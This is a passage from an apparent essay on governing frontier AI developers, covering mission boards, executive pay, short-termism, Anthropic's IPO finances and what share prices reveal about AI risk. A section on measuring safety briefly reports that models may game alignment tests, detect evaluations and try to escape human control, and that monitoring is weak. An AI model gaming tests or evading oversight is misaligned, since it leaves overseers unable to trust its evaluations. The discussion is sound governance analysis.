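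Scholars have drawn opposite conclusions about how these boards will act. *Amoral Drift* argues that they will do too little to protect the mission. The term comes from Hart and Zingales, who worried that publicly traded companies would give up their social commitments because of takeover bids and directors' mistaken belief that the law requires them to maximize profit. OpenAI and Anthropic guarded against pressure from shareholders, but the article identifies stronger pressure from "superstakeholders", the employees and suppliers who also own large stakes in the company.

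Start-ups pay in shares because they have little cash, and the shares change what their staff want. An employee with only a salary prefers a stable company that will still employ her in five years, while one with shares gains more from a risky strategy that might make her rich. In February 2024, OpenAI staff could sell shares at a price that valued the company at $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before. Microsoft had a stake and also supplied the computing power, and Altman once told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would effectively stop if Microsoft cut off its servers. Unlike ordinary shareholders, who can sell or sue, engineers and suppliers can stop the company from working. The article presents Altman's return in November 2023 as an example of this power, but describes its account of those days as speculation.

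Fried and Reiter accept that guardians may do too little, but add that guardians may also do too much, because investors cannot replace them and no incentive ties them to the mission. The worst outcome, which they call "double trouble", is that guardians harm investors and also defeat their own purpose. Fried and Reiter find this at Ben & Jerry's, the ice cream maker, and at OpenAI, where most of the directors lost their seats over the attempt to dismiss Altman. They know of only three companies with guardians whose mission conflicted sharply with investors' interests from the start. The third is Anthropic, where a large majority of shareholders can remove the guardians through a kill switch. With so few cases, Fried and Reiter can show that double trouble is possible but not how likely it is.

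The two predictions are compatible, because the same board could neglect precautions for years and then overreact in one weekend. Guardians who cannot measure their progress have trouble justifying a small precaution to staff who can see exactly what it costs, so they may forgo many such precautions. When they finally become alarmed, they may have few options left except their largest powers, such as dismissing the chief executive.

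Fried and Reiter recognize that a kill switch protects investors from the second failure but makes the first more likely. It also brings back the problem in the multitask model. The investors who vote can see what a precaution costs them but not what it prevents, so guardians who want to keep their seats have reason to give the cost more weight.

Which failure is worse depends on the size of the danger. With the figures from the release calculation, a guardian who blocks a model with a true risk of 0.05% costs society about $50 billion on average, while a guardian who approves a model with a true risk of 1% costs it about 18 times as much. This favors guardians who err on the side of caution. The case for caution is weaker if a mistaken intervention destroys the guardians' authority, because they then can't stop the next model, which may be more dangerous.

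### The available measures of safety

Both failures would be less likely if guardians had a trustworthy measure of safety. The simplest measure, the absence of disasters, is very weak evidence. A developer that runs a 1% risk of catastrophe every year has a 90% chance of getting through ten years without one, compared with 99% for a developer that runs a 0.1% risk. After ten years without a catastrophe, an observer would have almost no grounds for telling the two apart.

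Developers therefore try to measure danger in advance. A capability threshold is a level of ability, such as being able to help design a new biological weapon, at which a developer expects to need stronger precautions. Thresholds have an advantage over general promises because a company can test for an ability before anyone is hurt. However, they don't directly measure how careful the company is.

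Risk measures also become harder to apply as models improve. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on Anthropic's assessment of its own models, notes that the company's best task-based tests of automated research had saturated, meaning that models score too well for the tests to show further progress. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists changes since the previous edition to its thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. There may be good reasons to change a threshold that is no longer informative, but a director who sees that the company has not crossed a threshold also needs to check whether that threshold has changed.

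METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, examined how Anthropic applied its threshold for automated research. Part of the evidence was how much AI had sped up Anthropic's own work. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's public report described the speedup as "not yet by a factor of 2", while the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic considered that estimate more likely too high than too low, but still thought it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one indicator in the private report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

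Outsiders can check little of the evidence on how well a developer serves its mission. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to keep useful information from other developers. Much of that evidence also had several plausible readings. Profit figures can be uncertain too, but shareholders usually see audited accounts without redactions.

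METR also reviewed the August report's section on misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic had raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low". Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed with the new rating as a best guess, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less credit to the safeguards and to alignment training, which is meant to give a model the right aims. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made its monitoring look weaker than the public evidence did.

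The review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. Even so, the review shows why a risk rating is a poor basis for executives' pay. If a rating is low because the model is weak, a bonus for low ratings would reward executives even if they had not been careful. The bonus would also disappear as the models improved, when care mattered most.

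The word "low" also doesn't distinguish between the levels of risk that matter most to a board. Both boards in the release calculation could call a 1% risk low, but only the profit board would release the model.

Ratings can also overstate protection. The August report disclosed that one of the filters against known chemical and biological weapons had an eleven-month gap that was not noticed at the time, and Anthropic then revised its earlier assessment. A board that had linked pay to the original rating would have paid for protection that was partly missing.

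A model can score well on tests of its behavior without behaving well outside them. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether increasingly powerful systems might try to escape human control. Companies publish results from tests of how well models follow their developers' intentions, but it is hard to tell whether training has taught the models to game those tests. Anthropic's list of limitations includes the possibility that models detect evaluations more often than the company believes.

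Independent reviewers can still make such measures more useful. METR (2026) examined Anthropic's February report and concluded that the section on automated research did not adequately support its claim of very low risk. A board that heard only from the chief executive's staff would probably not have heard this criticism. Outside testers can also run the same tests on several companies' models, which makes it harder for each company to choose a test that favors its own.

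OpenAI's leaders have proposed a single number, perplexity, that every developer could report. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), Sam Altman and Greg Brockman suggested in November that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise them in steps. To pass each limit, a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards. The idea of using perplexity as the measure for these limits came from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

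Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If a model always gives the correct next word a probability of one in eight, its perplexity is 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words. A better model has a lower perplexity. Perplexity is easy to calculate and allows a direct comparison between models on the same text, which no verbal risk rating does.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published the company's figures on this measure and offered to collaborate, but objected that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. Kaplan also expected a limit on perplexity to push developers toward more reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and receives rewards for success. This can make a model much better at writing software or finding security flaws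 without making it better at predicting ordinary text, so a developer could stay within the limit while its models became more dangerous. Kaplan works for a competitor, but his objection follows from the multitask model, in which limiting one measured route to greater ability shifts effort to unmeasured routes.

Even a perplexity figure that could not be gamed would measure only a model's ability, so someone else would have to judge whether the safeguards were adequate. The proposal could still slow a race if developers trusted one another's numbers, but a foundation or trust could not use it to measure how well its directors were serving the mission.

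Some people judge a developer by what it gives up for safety. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) recounts how Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered the critic Nathan Calvin with a list of costly decisions, including strict filters against biological misuse and a delay to a model called Mythos. Calvin's own list included the removal of Anthropic's unilateral commitments to slow or stop when it could not give enough assurance about risk. Amodei defended that change as necessary for flexibility. Forgone revenue is easier to estimate than prevented harm, and a company that never gives anything up is probably not putting its mission first. But the cost of a precaution is a poor measure of its value, and a mission board that took pride in large sacrifices could take excessive precautions as a result.

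### Measuring profit in a young company

Defenders of mission boards can reply that profit is not such a clear measure either, at least in a fast-growing company. For example, Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) reports revenue of $17 billion for the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. The company had an operating loss of $567 million, about 3% of revenue, which it blamed mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts. Its net loss was $23.3 billion, about 41 times its operating loss.

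Most of the difference was an accounting charge on convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. Such a charge usually arises when the shares become more valuable, because the lender's right to receive them then becomes a larger liability for the company. The company pays out no cash, and the loss can grow because investors have become more optimistic. A board that tied executive pay to net income would have cut it sharply for the quarter, one that used operating income would have cut it slightly, and one that used revenue would have paid executives generously.

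None of these figures shows whether the computing contracts were a good investment, because that depends on what the company earns from them over several years. Jensen can answer that the goal was always the company's market value rather than one quarter's earnings, but stock prices also depend on guesses about distant profits.

The difficulty of measuring profit weakens the case for large profit bonuses. In the multitask formula, noisier profit means a larger σ². If rσ² rises from 1 to 4 and C12 is 0.5, the best bonus falls from 0.29 to about 0.13. A young developer whose earnings swing with accounting charges should therefore pay less for measured profit than a mature one, even if its board gives safety no extra weight.

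Profit is still much easier to check than safety. Investors can split the net loss into its parts, argue over each and compare their forecasts with the cash that the company later collects. If the computing contracts were a mistake, the accounts will show it within a few years. But if a developer takes a 1% risk of catastrophe and is lucky, its records will not show that it took the risk.

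## Whether shareholder pressure makes boards short-sighted

Critics of shareholder pressure often mix up two complaints. One is short-termism, in which a board gives up greater long-run value for near-term results. The other is that boards ignore harm to outsiders. Suppose a developer could spend $1 billion today on security that would save it $3 billion in lawsuits five years from now. At a discount rate of 15%, that saving is worth about $1.5 billion today, so a far-sighted profit-seeking board would spend the money and a short-sighted one might not. But if the $1 billion would instead prevent $50 billion of harm to strangers next month, and the company would have to pay only $500 million of that, both boards would refuse because the spending would lose the company money.

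A longer planning horizon does not by itself give a company a reason to prevent harm that falls on others. In *Missing the Target* (2022), the legal scholar Mark Roe argues that people blame short-termism for problems such as carbon pollution that arise mainly because companies do not pay for the damage.

Patient owners can make an AI race worse, because an early lead is worth more to an owner who cares about profits in 2040. But they also have more to lose in a disaster, as the release calculation showed.

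### Waste that fools nobody

Stein (1989), in *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms*, showed that executives can keep cutting useful research to improve this quarter's earnings even if investors see through it. This weakens a common defense of the stock market, which is that investors would not be fooled by such cuts. A simplified version of the model, with invented figures, shows why the cuts can continue.

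A company has underlying earnings of $5 billion this year, but investors see only what it reports. The chief executive can borrow earnings from the future, for example by discounting early sales or postponing maintenance. Bringing forward b billion dollars lowers the company's true value by kb²/2 billion, so the first dollars borrowed cost almost nothing and each further dollar costs more. Each extra dollar of earnings that investors take to be genuine adds m dollars to the company's market value. The chief executive puts weight π on today's market value and 1 − π on the company's true value.

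She takes investors' expectations as given and keeps borrowing until the gain from one more dollar, πm, equals its cost to her, (1 − π)kb. That gives

b = πm / ((1 − π)k).

If π is 0.1, m is 9 and k is 1, she brings forward $1 billion of earnings and destroys $0.5 billion of value. The company reports earnings of $6 billion. Investors understand her incentives, subtract the $1 billion and correctly conclude that underlying earnings are $5 billion.

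She gains nothing from the inflated figure, but stopping would leave her worse off. If she reported the true $5 billion, investors would still subtract $1 billion, conclude that underlying earnings were only $4 billion and mark the company down by $9 billion. Under her weights, that loss counts for $0.9 billion, twice the $0.45 billion she would gain from avoiding the waste. Shareholders would be better off if she could prove that she had stopped.

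The waste rises quickly with the executive's concern for today's share price. Doubling π to 0.2 raises the borrowing to $2.25 billion and the waste to about $2.5 billion. She is likely to care most about today's price when she is about to sell shares, the company is about to raise money, or a buyer might take the company over cheaply.

Cutting a safety test short can bring revenue forward but make a costly failure more likely. Investors who see weak revenue may not know whether the company delayed a model for more testing or built one that customers didn't want. A developer can reduce this confusion by announcing the delay and letting outside evaluators confirm the reason. Stein's reasoning therefore suggests that shareholder pressure does the most damage to precautions investors never hear about, such as the thoroughness of an internal review.

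The model does not imply that frequent trading makes companies short-sighted. *Shareholder Trading Practices and Corporate Investment Horizons* points out that if the share price rises when a company announces a good long-term project, a shareholder can profit by selling the following week, without waiting for the project to pay off. The paper considers other possible causes of short-sightedness, such as trades unrelated to a company's prospects, which make prices more volatile and can make capital more expensive.

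Executives can also inflate figures other than earnings. Aghion and Stein (2008) treat a company's choice between sales growth and profit margins as a multitask problem like Holmstrom and Milgrom's, and study how that choice interacts with the measure the stock market emphasizes. Investors in a young AI developer may tolerate losses for years but react badly to one quarter of slow growth. Such a company can be short-sighted about revenue or its models' rankings even if it is patient about profit.

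### Evidence that the pressure is real

Many executives admit to the behavior that Stein described. For *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting* (2005), Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal surveyed 401 financial executives and interviewed another 20. A majority said they would not start a worthwhile project if it meant missing analysts' consensus forecast of the current quarter's earnings. In an earlier version of the paper, the researchers reported that 78% would give up economic value for smooth earnings. In a related article, *Value Destruction and Financial Reporting Decisions*, they concluded that companies destroy more value by pursuing earnings targets than investors had lost in the high-profile frauds of the time.

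The survey took place in late 2003, soon after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom had made it dangerous to manipulate the books, which may partly explain why executives preferred to change real spending. Executives also reported only what they would do, so the survey doesn't measure how much they gave up.

*Corporate Investment and Stock Market Listing* (Asker, Farre-Mensa and Ljungqvist, 2015) compared listed US companies with private ones of similar size in the same industries. The listed companies invested roughly half as much relative to their assets, and they increased investment less when opportunities improved. The difference was greatest in industries where share prices react most strongly to earnings news, as we would expect if shareholder pressure made companies short-sighted. However, companies choose whether to list, and those that do may differ in ways the researchers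 could not observe.

*Does Going Public Affect Innovation?* (Bernstein, 2015) compares technology companies that completed a listing with others that filed for one and then withdrew. A fall in the Nasdaq index soon after filing makes withdrawal more likely but has little to do with the quality of a particular company's research, so it sorts companies into the two groups somewhat at random. After listing, the quality of companies' own inventions, measured by how often later patents cited them, fell by about 40%. Skilled inventors left and those who stayed became less productive, but the listed companies also hired new inventors and bought more inventions from outside. Going public changed how the companies innovated rather than simply making them neglect the long term.

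Executives' pay offers a more direct test, because executives care more about today's share price when their shares vest (become theirs to sell). Companies usually set vesting dates years in advance, so the dates are unlikely to reflect current investment opportunities. *Equity Vesting and Investment* (Edmans, Fang and Lewellen, 2017) found that investment grew more slowly when more of a chief executive's shares were about to vest, though the reductions came to a fraction of 1% of a company's assets. *The Long-Term Consequences of Short-Term Incentives* (Edmans, Fang and Huang, 2022) linked vesting to more share buybacks and acquisitions, followed by poorer returns over the next few years.

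In *The Macro Impact of Short-Termism*, Terry (2023) found that research spending grew more slowly at companies that just met analysts' profit forecasts than at those that just missed. This suggests that some companies cut research to reach the target.

These studies all measure investment, patents or returns, not safety. Precautions are probably at least as vulnerable to cuts as research is, since they also cost money now and their benefits are harder to see. But a developer under pressure to grow might cut safety work while spending more on research that makes its models more capable.

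### The case against short-termism

Defenders of shareholder pressure accept that some executives cut useful spending to hit a target, but doubt that this does much harm overall. In *Are U.S. Companies Too Short-Term Oriented?* (2018), the economist Steven Kaplan notes that critics have warned about short-termism since around 1980. If the critics had been right, corporate profits should have suffered by then, but profits were near record highs. Private investors should also have been able to earn exceptional returns by funding the projects listed companies neglected, and Kaplan finds no sign of this in venture capital returns.

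Roe adds that total US spending on research and development has risen during the supposed age of short-termism. Money that large companies return to shareholders can also go to younger companies with better uses for it. These economy-wide figures are good evidence that investment has not collapsed overall, but they could hide serious neglect at a few companies, and a few companies are enough to cause an AI catastrophe. High profits also don't show whether a company is harming others.

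The legal scholar Lucian Bebchuk challenges the usual remedy of protecting boards from shareholders. Protected directors may take a longer view, but they may also keep a poor chief executive or waste money for longer. *The Long-Term Effects of Hedge Fund Activism* (Bebchuk, Brav and Jiang, 2015) followed about 2,000 campaigns in which hedge funds pressed companies to change. It found that the companies' operating performance improved over the following five years, and it found no evidence that early gains reduced later ones. Funds choose their targets, though, so some of those companies might have recovered anyway.

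The evidence comparing listed and private companies is also more mixed than Asker, Farre-Mensa and Ljungqvist's result suggests. Feldman, Kawano, Patel and colleagues (*Investment Differences between Public and Private Firms*, 2021) used US tax returns and found that listed companies invested more than similar private ones, especially in research. Acharya and Xu (*Financial Dependence and Innovation*, 2017) found that listed companies produced more and better patents than private ones in industries that rely heavily on outside capital, but not in other industries. Frontier AI relies on outside capital to an extreme degree, so this result may fit it better than an average across the economy does.

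The evidence supports a modest form of short-termism at particular moments, such as at the end of a quarter or when an executive's shares vest, but not the view that shareholders generally refuse to pay for long-term returns.

### Patient capital and near deadlines

Investors have been patient with AI developers. Anthropic's commitments for computing and other infrastructure came to about $895 billion in early November 2026 and run until 2045, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $895 Billion in Infrastructure Commitments Run Through 2045* (2026). Investors bought $81.3 billion of the company's shares knowing about these commitments and knowing that its growth had slowed in the third quarter. People who cared only about profits over the next few quarters would have had little reason to buy.

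Shareholders' patience concerns revenue and profits, however, and a shareholder can wait twenty years for a return without considering outsiders. Some buyers may also have planned to sell within weeks. They would have a strong interest in the next piece of news, though their plans alone would not make the company short-sighted.

The same developers face deadlines weeks or months away. A rival's release can draw away customers within days. A private developer must persuade investors at each funding round that it is keeping up, so in Stein's terms it puts more weight on its current valuation just before the round closes. Listing its shares replaces some of these irregular deadlines with four earnings reports a year.

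Public shareholders cannot vote out the majority of Anthropic's board, but the share price can still affect what the company does. In NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026), Harvard law professor Roberto Tallarita said that the price would react to safety decisions that hurt profits, and that investors would then have reasons to press the company. According to the same report, Anthropic's 5,300 employees have combined holdings worth an estimated $232 billion, or about $44 million each on average. Staff other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day of trading. A fall in the price would therefore cost the people who build and test the models a lot of money.

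Wealth might also make some employees more independent, since an engineer who has already sold $4 million of shares can more easily afford to resign over a safety dispute. On the day of the listing, Amodei promised that the company would take as long as necessary to make its systems safe and said it "will not bend to either business nor political pressure". He added that the listing had strengthened its finances and its resolve. Investors will be better able to judge that promise after a safety delay first hurts quarterly results.

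### Whether a developer can afford to pause

In *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, Sharma (2026) proposes that before approving a launch, directors ask the finance chief how a 90-day delay would affect cash, forecasts and pay, and which computing bills would continue. A board that has never budgeted for a pause may find its formal power to order one useless.

A rough version of the test suggests that Anthropic could afford a single pause. By 10 November its compute commitments had risen to $900.9 billion, with $70.7 billion due in the year after September 2026, or about $17 billion per 90 days (EconoTimes, *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045*, 2026). Delaying a new model would not stop sales of existing ones, but even if all revenue stopped, 90 days of these payments would use only about 13% of the $131 billion that Anthropic had on hand in October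 (Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026). The listing and a private placement then raised about $107 billion more.

Years of slower growth would be harder to afford. The company expects $451.6 billion of the commitments to arise before the end of 2030, an average of about $106 billion a year. Annualized revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was only about $67 billion, and some of that must pay for staff and other costs. The company acknowledges the consequence in its prospectus: "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly". *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) contrasts these obligations with the company's contracts with customers, many of whom can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice.

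The contracts also make each pause more expensive, even when the company has plenty of cash. Anthropic earns a little over two dollars of revenue for every dollar it spends on computing infrastructure, according to Kahn. Suppose a delay loses $5 billion of revenue. If the company paid only for the computing it used, it might save nearly $2.5 billion, reducing the cost of the delay to a little over $2.5 billion. If it must pay for the computing anyway, the delay costs the full $5 billion.

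This calculation overstates the difference in two ways. A developer that pauses a release can use the idle computers for safety tests or other research, so the money is not all wasted. Some of the commitments are also flexible. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026), $213.8 billion of the total is subject to contractual conditions or termination rights, but about three-quarters is not. An agreement with Musk's xAI for up to $84.5 billion of computing was largely cancelable with 90 days' notice, according to KSL's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*, which describes an earlier draft of the prospectus.

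Anthropic has made firmer commitments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft. It must pay them at least $276.2 billion whether or not it uses the capacity, but it pays only as they deliver it, as Sean (2026) explains in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*. Some of the bills would therefore come later if data centers were late, but not if Anthropic decided to pause.

Anthropic can protect itself by selling longer contracts, and it has begun offering discounts to business customers who commit to a minimum spend over several years. In June 2026 it had about $10.8 billion of such contracted revenue still to come, less than two months of sales at the third quarter's pace. Most customers could still move to a competitor during a long pause. That may help explain why, in Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic will slow its frontier development only if the rest of the industry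 does too. Protecting a board from shareholders' votes does not remove this pressure, because a mission board with the same contracts and rivals would face the same bills.

Large fixed commitments are most dangerous if growth is slower than expected. A developer running short of cash has to please the investors who might supply more. A board that wants to be able to pause in 2029 therefore has to consider this risk when it signs computing contracts in 2026.

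### OpenAI's postponed listing

In September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, implied that shareholder pressure was a reason to stay private. The company had filed confidentially for a listing in June, but Altman told Fortune that it would not list in 2026 and that, with everything happening in safety, this was "an ill-advised moment to go public". *OpenAI's IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount* (Estrada, 2026) describes his statement as the first on-the-record confirmation that OpenAI would not list that year. The company gave no new date.

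Altman said that OpenAI needed to work on safety, alignment, and cooperation between the industry and governments, and that he was happy to do so "as a private company" (Berkowitz and Phifer, 2026, *OpenAI delaying IPO amid AI safety concerns, Sam Altman says*). He also defended OpenAI's complicated structure, saying the company had to be able to make decisions "not obviously in the interest of our business and our shareholders" (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*).

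Reporters had already heard other explanations. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, had told staff that the company would list in 2027 or sooner. In June, Altman had reportedly turned down an earlier listing at a lower price because he wanted a valuation of $1 trillion. Ma adds that SpaceX's listing was a major concern at the time, since its shares had jumped and then quickly fallen, and that markets were generally unsettled. Stan counts three successive explanations for the 2027 date (valuation, readiness and safety) but notes that the earlier two do not make the safety explanation false.

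The explanations are compatible. A company that expects to delay models for safety has good reason to avoid new shareholders who would object, and it loses little by waiting if it also expects a poor price. The postponement is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI gave up money for safety. It would have been stronger evidence if investors had been offering the price Altman wanted.

Staying private also removes only part of the pressure. OpenAI still competes for customers and needs capital, and private investors can ask about a delayed model too. Anthropic had similar concerns but chose to list. Amodei called for slower AI development on the day Fortune published Altman's remarks, and took his company public ten weeks later.

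## What share prices and other financial signals reveal about AI risk

An executive who watches the share price may cut corners to please investors, but she may also learn about risk from it. Defenders of profit boards think that financial signals such as share prices, bond yields and insurance premiums reflect more information about risk than any committee could gather. How far this is true of AI depends on which risks cost investors money and whether anyone can profit by correcting a wrong price.

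### The case for prices

Thousands of people trade a large company's shares, and they know different things. One has used its products, another has read its contracts, and a third has studied how similar companies failed. Anyone who thinks the price is too high can sell, which pushes it down. Under the efficient market hypothesis, prices therefore reflect all public information, and nobody can expect to beat the market consistently. Prices can still be wrong under this hypothesis. The economists Chow, Halperin and Mazlish explained in an essay first posted in January 2023 that today's price is almost certainly wrong, but that nobody knows whether it is too high or too low.

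Investors can sometimes work out facts that have not been made public. After the space shuttle Challenger exploded, they seem to have identified the responsible contractor before any definitive information was public. In 1954, after the announcement of hydrogen bomb tests, shares in lithium producers rose 461% while those of companies producing other radioactive metals stayed flat. The economist Armen Alchian inferred that the bombs used lithium and wrote a paper saying so, but his employer, the research institute RAND, suppressed it.

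Traders can profit from finding bad news about a listed company. An investor who discovers a hidden flaw that will cut the company's value by 10% can make $100 million by betting $1 billion against its shares, so she can afford an expensive investigation. Within minutes of an announcement, the company's board gets an opinion from people who do not work for the chief executive. Nobody has a similar incentive to find a mission board's mistakes. A foundation's directors who underestimate a danger lose no money and may never learn that they were wrong.

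### Harms that do not reach the price

Investors value a share by what they expect it to pay them. If p is the chance of a catastrophe that wipes out the company and V is the company's value without one, its market value should be about

(1 − p)V.

Harm to people other than the company's owners lowers the share price only if investors expect it to cost the company money through damages, regulation or lost customers. If a product has a 20% chance of causing $50 billion of harm, and courts would make the company pay a tenth of that, the expected harm is $10 billion but the owners' expected cost is only $1 billion. For a company worth $1 trillion, that would lower the share price by 0.1%.

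The gap between what the public and shareholders stand to lose is far wider for the largest dangers. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) uses the value people place on their own lives to estimate that avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person. For roughly 340 million Americans, that comes to $34 trillion. If the same event would also destroy a trillion-dollar developer, a 1% chance of it costs the developer's owners $10 billion through their shares. The owners also value their own lives, but selling their shares would not make them safer, so this concern does not affect what they will pay for the shares.

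### The bet that nobody can collect

A share price can also fail to reflect the owners' own losses if nobody gains by correcting it. Suppose a trader believes that AI has a 10% chance of destroying a developer next year, while other investors ignore the possibility and expect the shares to rise 10%. She borrows $1 million of shares and sells them, planning to buy them back later for less. If the disaster would bankrupt the company but leave the economy functioning, she has a 10% chance of making $1 million and a 90% chance of losing $100,000. Her average gain is $10,000 before fees, so traders like her have some reason to push the price down.

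If the disaster would kill everyone, the same bet is worthless. She still loses $100,000 nine times in ten, and the tenth time there is nobody to pay her and nothing to buy. However confident she is, she does better by not betting, which leaves the price unchanged.

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) derives a more general version of this result. Investors give no weight to money that arrives after human extinction, so the chance of extinction by a given date reduces the present value of every payment due on that date by the same proportion. The relative price of two such payments therefore contains no information about that chance. Fear of extinction should not make an AI developer's 2040 dividend cheaper relative to a government bond that pays out in 2040, because it reduces the value of both equally in percentage terms.

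The trader could still profit if other investors became alarmed before the disaster. Chow and colleagues use this point to defend markets, arguing that anyone who refuses to bet must believe both that AI would overtake humanity too suddenly for prices to adjust and that traders are bad at anticipating events. But even if the danger grew gradually, the trader might not profit. She has to pay fees and cover losses while she waits, and she may run out of money before others agree with her.

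Borrowing avoids part of the problem, because the borrower gets her money first. In an example from the same essay, a person who thinks humanity has a 50% chance of being extinct next year can borrow $10 at no interest. On average, she would repay $5. She gains by borrowing and spending the money now as long as the interest rate is below 100%. For this reason, economists who look for fears of extinction in market data mostly study interest rates rather than shares.

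### How large the signal would be

Even when traders can collect their winnings, the signal may be too small to notice. If p rises from 1% to 2%, the share price falls by about 1% under the formula above, which is a quarter of a typical day's movement if the shares usually move 4% a day. In the earlier release calculation, the mission board would accept a risk of at most about 0.1%. A change of that size would move the price by only a fortieth of a typical day's movement, so a board that watched the market could miss the whole range of risk that a mission board cares about.

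A lasting danger would show up more clearly in the share price. Investors often value a company by dividing next year's payout by the gap between the return they require and the rate at which they expect payouts to grow. If that gap is 5 percentage points, the shares are worth 20 times the payout. An extra 1% chance of ruin in every future year widens the gap to 6 points and reduces the value to 16.7 times the payout, a fall of 17%. A board would notice the fall but couldn't easily tell what caused it, because slower growth or higher interest rates could have the same effect.

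The yields lenders demand could be more informative than share prices because lenders don't share in the profits if things go well. If lenders expect to recover nothing after a catastrophe, an extra 1% yearly chance of one should add about a percentage point to the yield, which would be a large increase for a financially strong borrower.

Researchers can also look for small effects with an event study, which averages the price changes around many events and tests whether the result is larger than chance would produce. If a share typically moves 4% a day, they would need about 64 similar incidents for an average fall of 1% to stand out clearly from the noise. Until 2026 investors could not buy listed shares in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI, so safety incidents at those companies could affect only the shares of partners or rivals. The effect is also harder to detect when the developer is a division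 of a larger company. If the division made up a tenth of its parent's value, an incident that cut the division's value by 10% would lower the parent's shares by only 1%.

The closest evidence from event studies concerns model releases rather than accidents. Andrews and Farboodi looked at 30 releases between November 2022 and December 2025 and found no clear pattern around them in the S&P 500 index of large US companies, or in the shares of Nvidia, which makes chips for several developers. Some releases may have changed investors' views of both profits and dangers, and the effects on share prices could have offset each other. Bond prices showed a clearer pattern. The extra yield that companies pay compared with the government rose around releases that disappointed forecasters of AI progress, but not around those that impressed them. Lenders seem to have worried more that progress would be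 weak than that it would be dangerous.

### Anthropic's first weeks of trading

Anthropic's listing gave investors their first chance to trade shares in a developer with a mission board. The shares, offered at $83, opened at $111.50 on November 19 and closed at $97.17, 17% above the offer price, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above IPO Price After Early Retreat* (2026). Five days later they fell as low as $75.61 and closed at $81.91, according to Faridi's *Anthropic ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark* (2026). Fortune reported that by December 4 they were about 45% above the offer price, which is roughly $120.

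| Date in 2026 | Price | Change from the offer price | Chance of ruin that would explain the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 19, close | $97.17 | +17% | 19% |
| November 24, close | $81.91 | −1% | 32% |
| December 4 | About $120 | About +45% | 0% |

The last column shows why it would be a mistake to read these movements as changes in investors' estimates of the chance of catastrophe. Its figures are based on the assumptions that the company is always worth $120 a share if it survives and that investors saw no danger on December 4. Investors would then have put the chance of ruin at 19% on the first day, 32% the following Tuesday and zero a week and a half later. If they saw some danger on December 4, the earlier figures would be higher.

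Anthropic's share price could have moved for many ordinary reasons. The Nasdaq Composite fell 2.3% on the first day. *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO* (Tangermann, 2026) describes investors who were already wary of the debt behind data centers, upheaval at Nvidia and the election of lawmakers who oppose data centers. The first day's gain is also a poor measure of news, since underwriters typically set the offer price below the price they expect in trading. Inquisitr's *Anthropic shares drop below $83 IPO price in 13% sell-off* (2026) said the cause of the later fall was "not immediately clear". An analyst quoted in *Anthropic shares fall below their $83 IPO price for the first time* (Dina, 2026) called the fall "the real price discovery", meaning investors were only then settling on what the company was worth.

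Anthropic's directors also couldn't learn much about AI risk from investors' decisions to buy its shares. Tangermann notes that the prospectus had warned investors that AI could pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity. Some buyers may have thought such a disaster very unlikely. Others may have paid the same price despite thinking it quite likely, because their money would be useless afterwards whether or not they had bought the shares.

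The board could learn more from how Anthropic's share price moves in the minutes after a specific announcement, such as a delayed release, particularly if it compared the move with those of other AI companies. In the earlier release calculation, two extra months of testing were worth about $5 billion to the owners and $500 billion to society. If the delay cost the owners $8 billion in lost sales, the company's market value should fall by $3 billion, or 0.3% if it was worth $1 trillion, even though the delay was clearly good for the world. The fall would give the directors a rough idea of what their caution cost shareholders, but it would not measure the benefit to anyone else.

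Options might provide a more direct measure of extreme losses. A put option gives its owner the right to sell a share at a set price, so an option to sell at $10 is valuable mainly if the company collapses. According to Inquisitr, traders had exchanged almost 500,000 Anthropic options by noon on November 24, some betting on further falls and others on a recovery. Directors could follow the price of options that pay out in a collapse, but fraud or defeat by a rival could also cause one. These prices would also leave out the worst disasters, because options can pay out only if the financial system still works.

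### Reading expectations from interest rates

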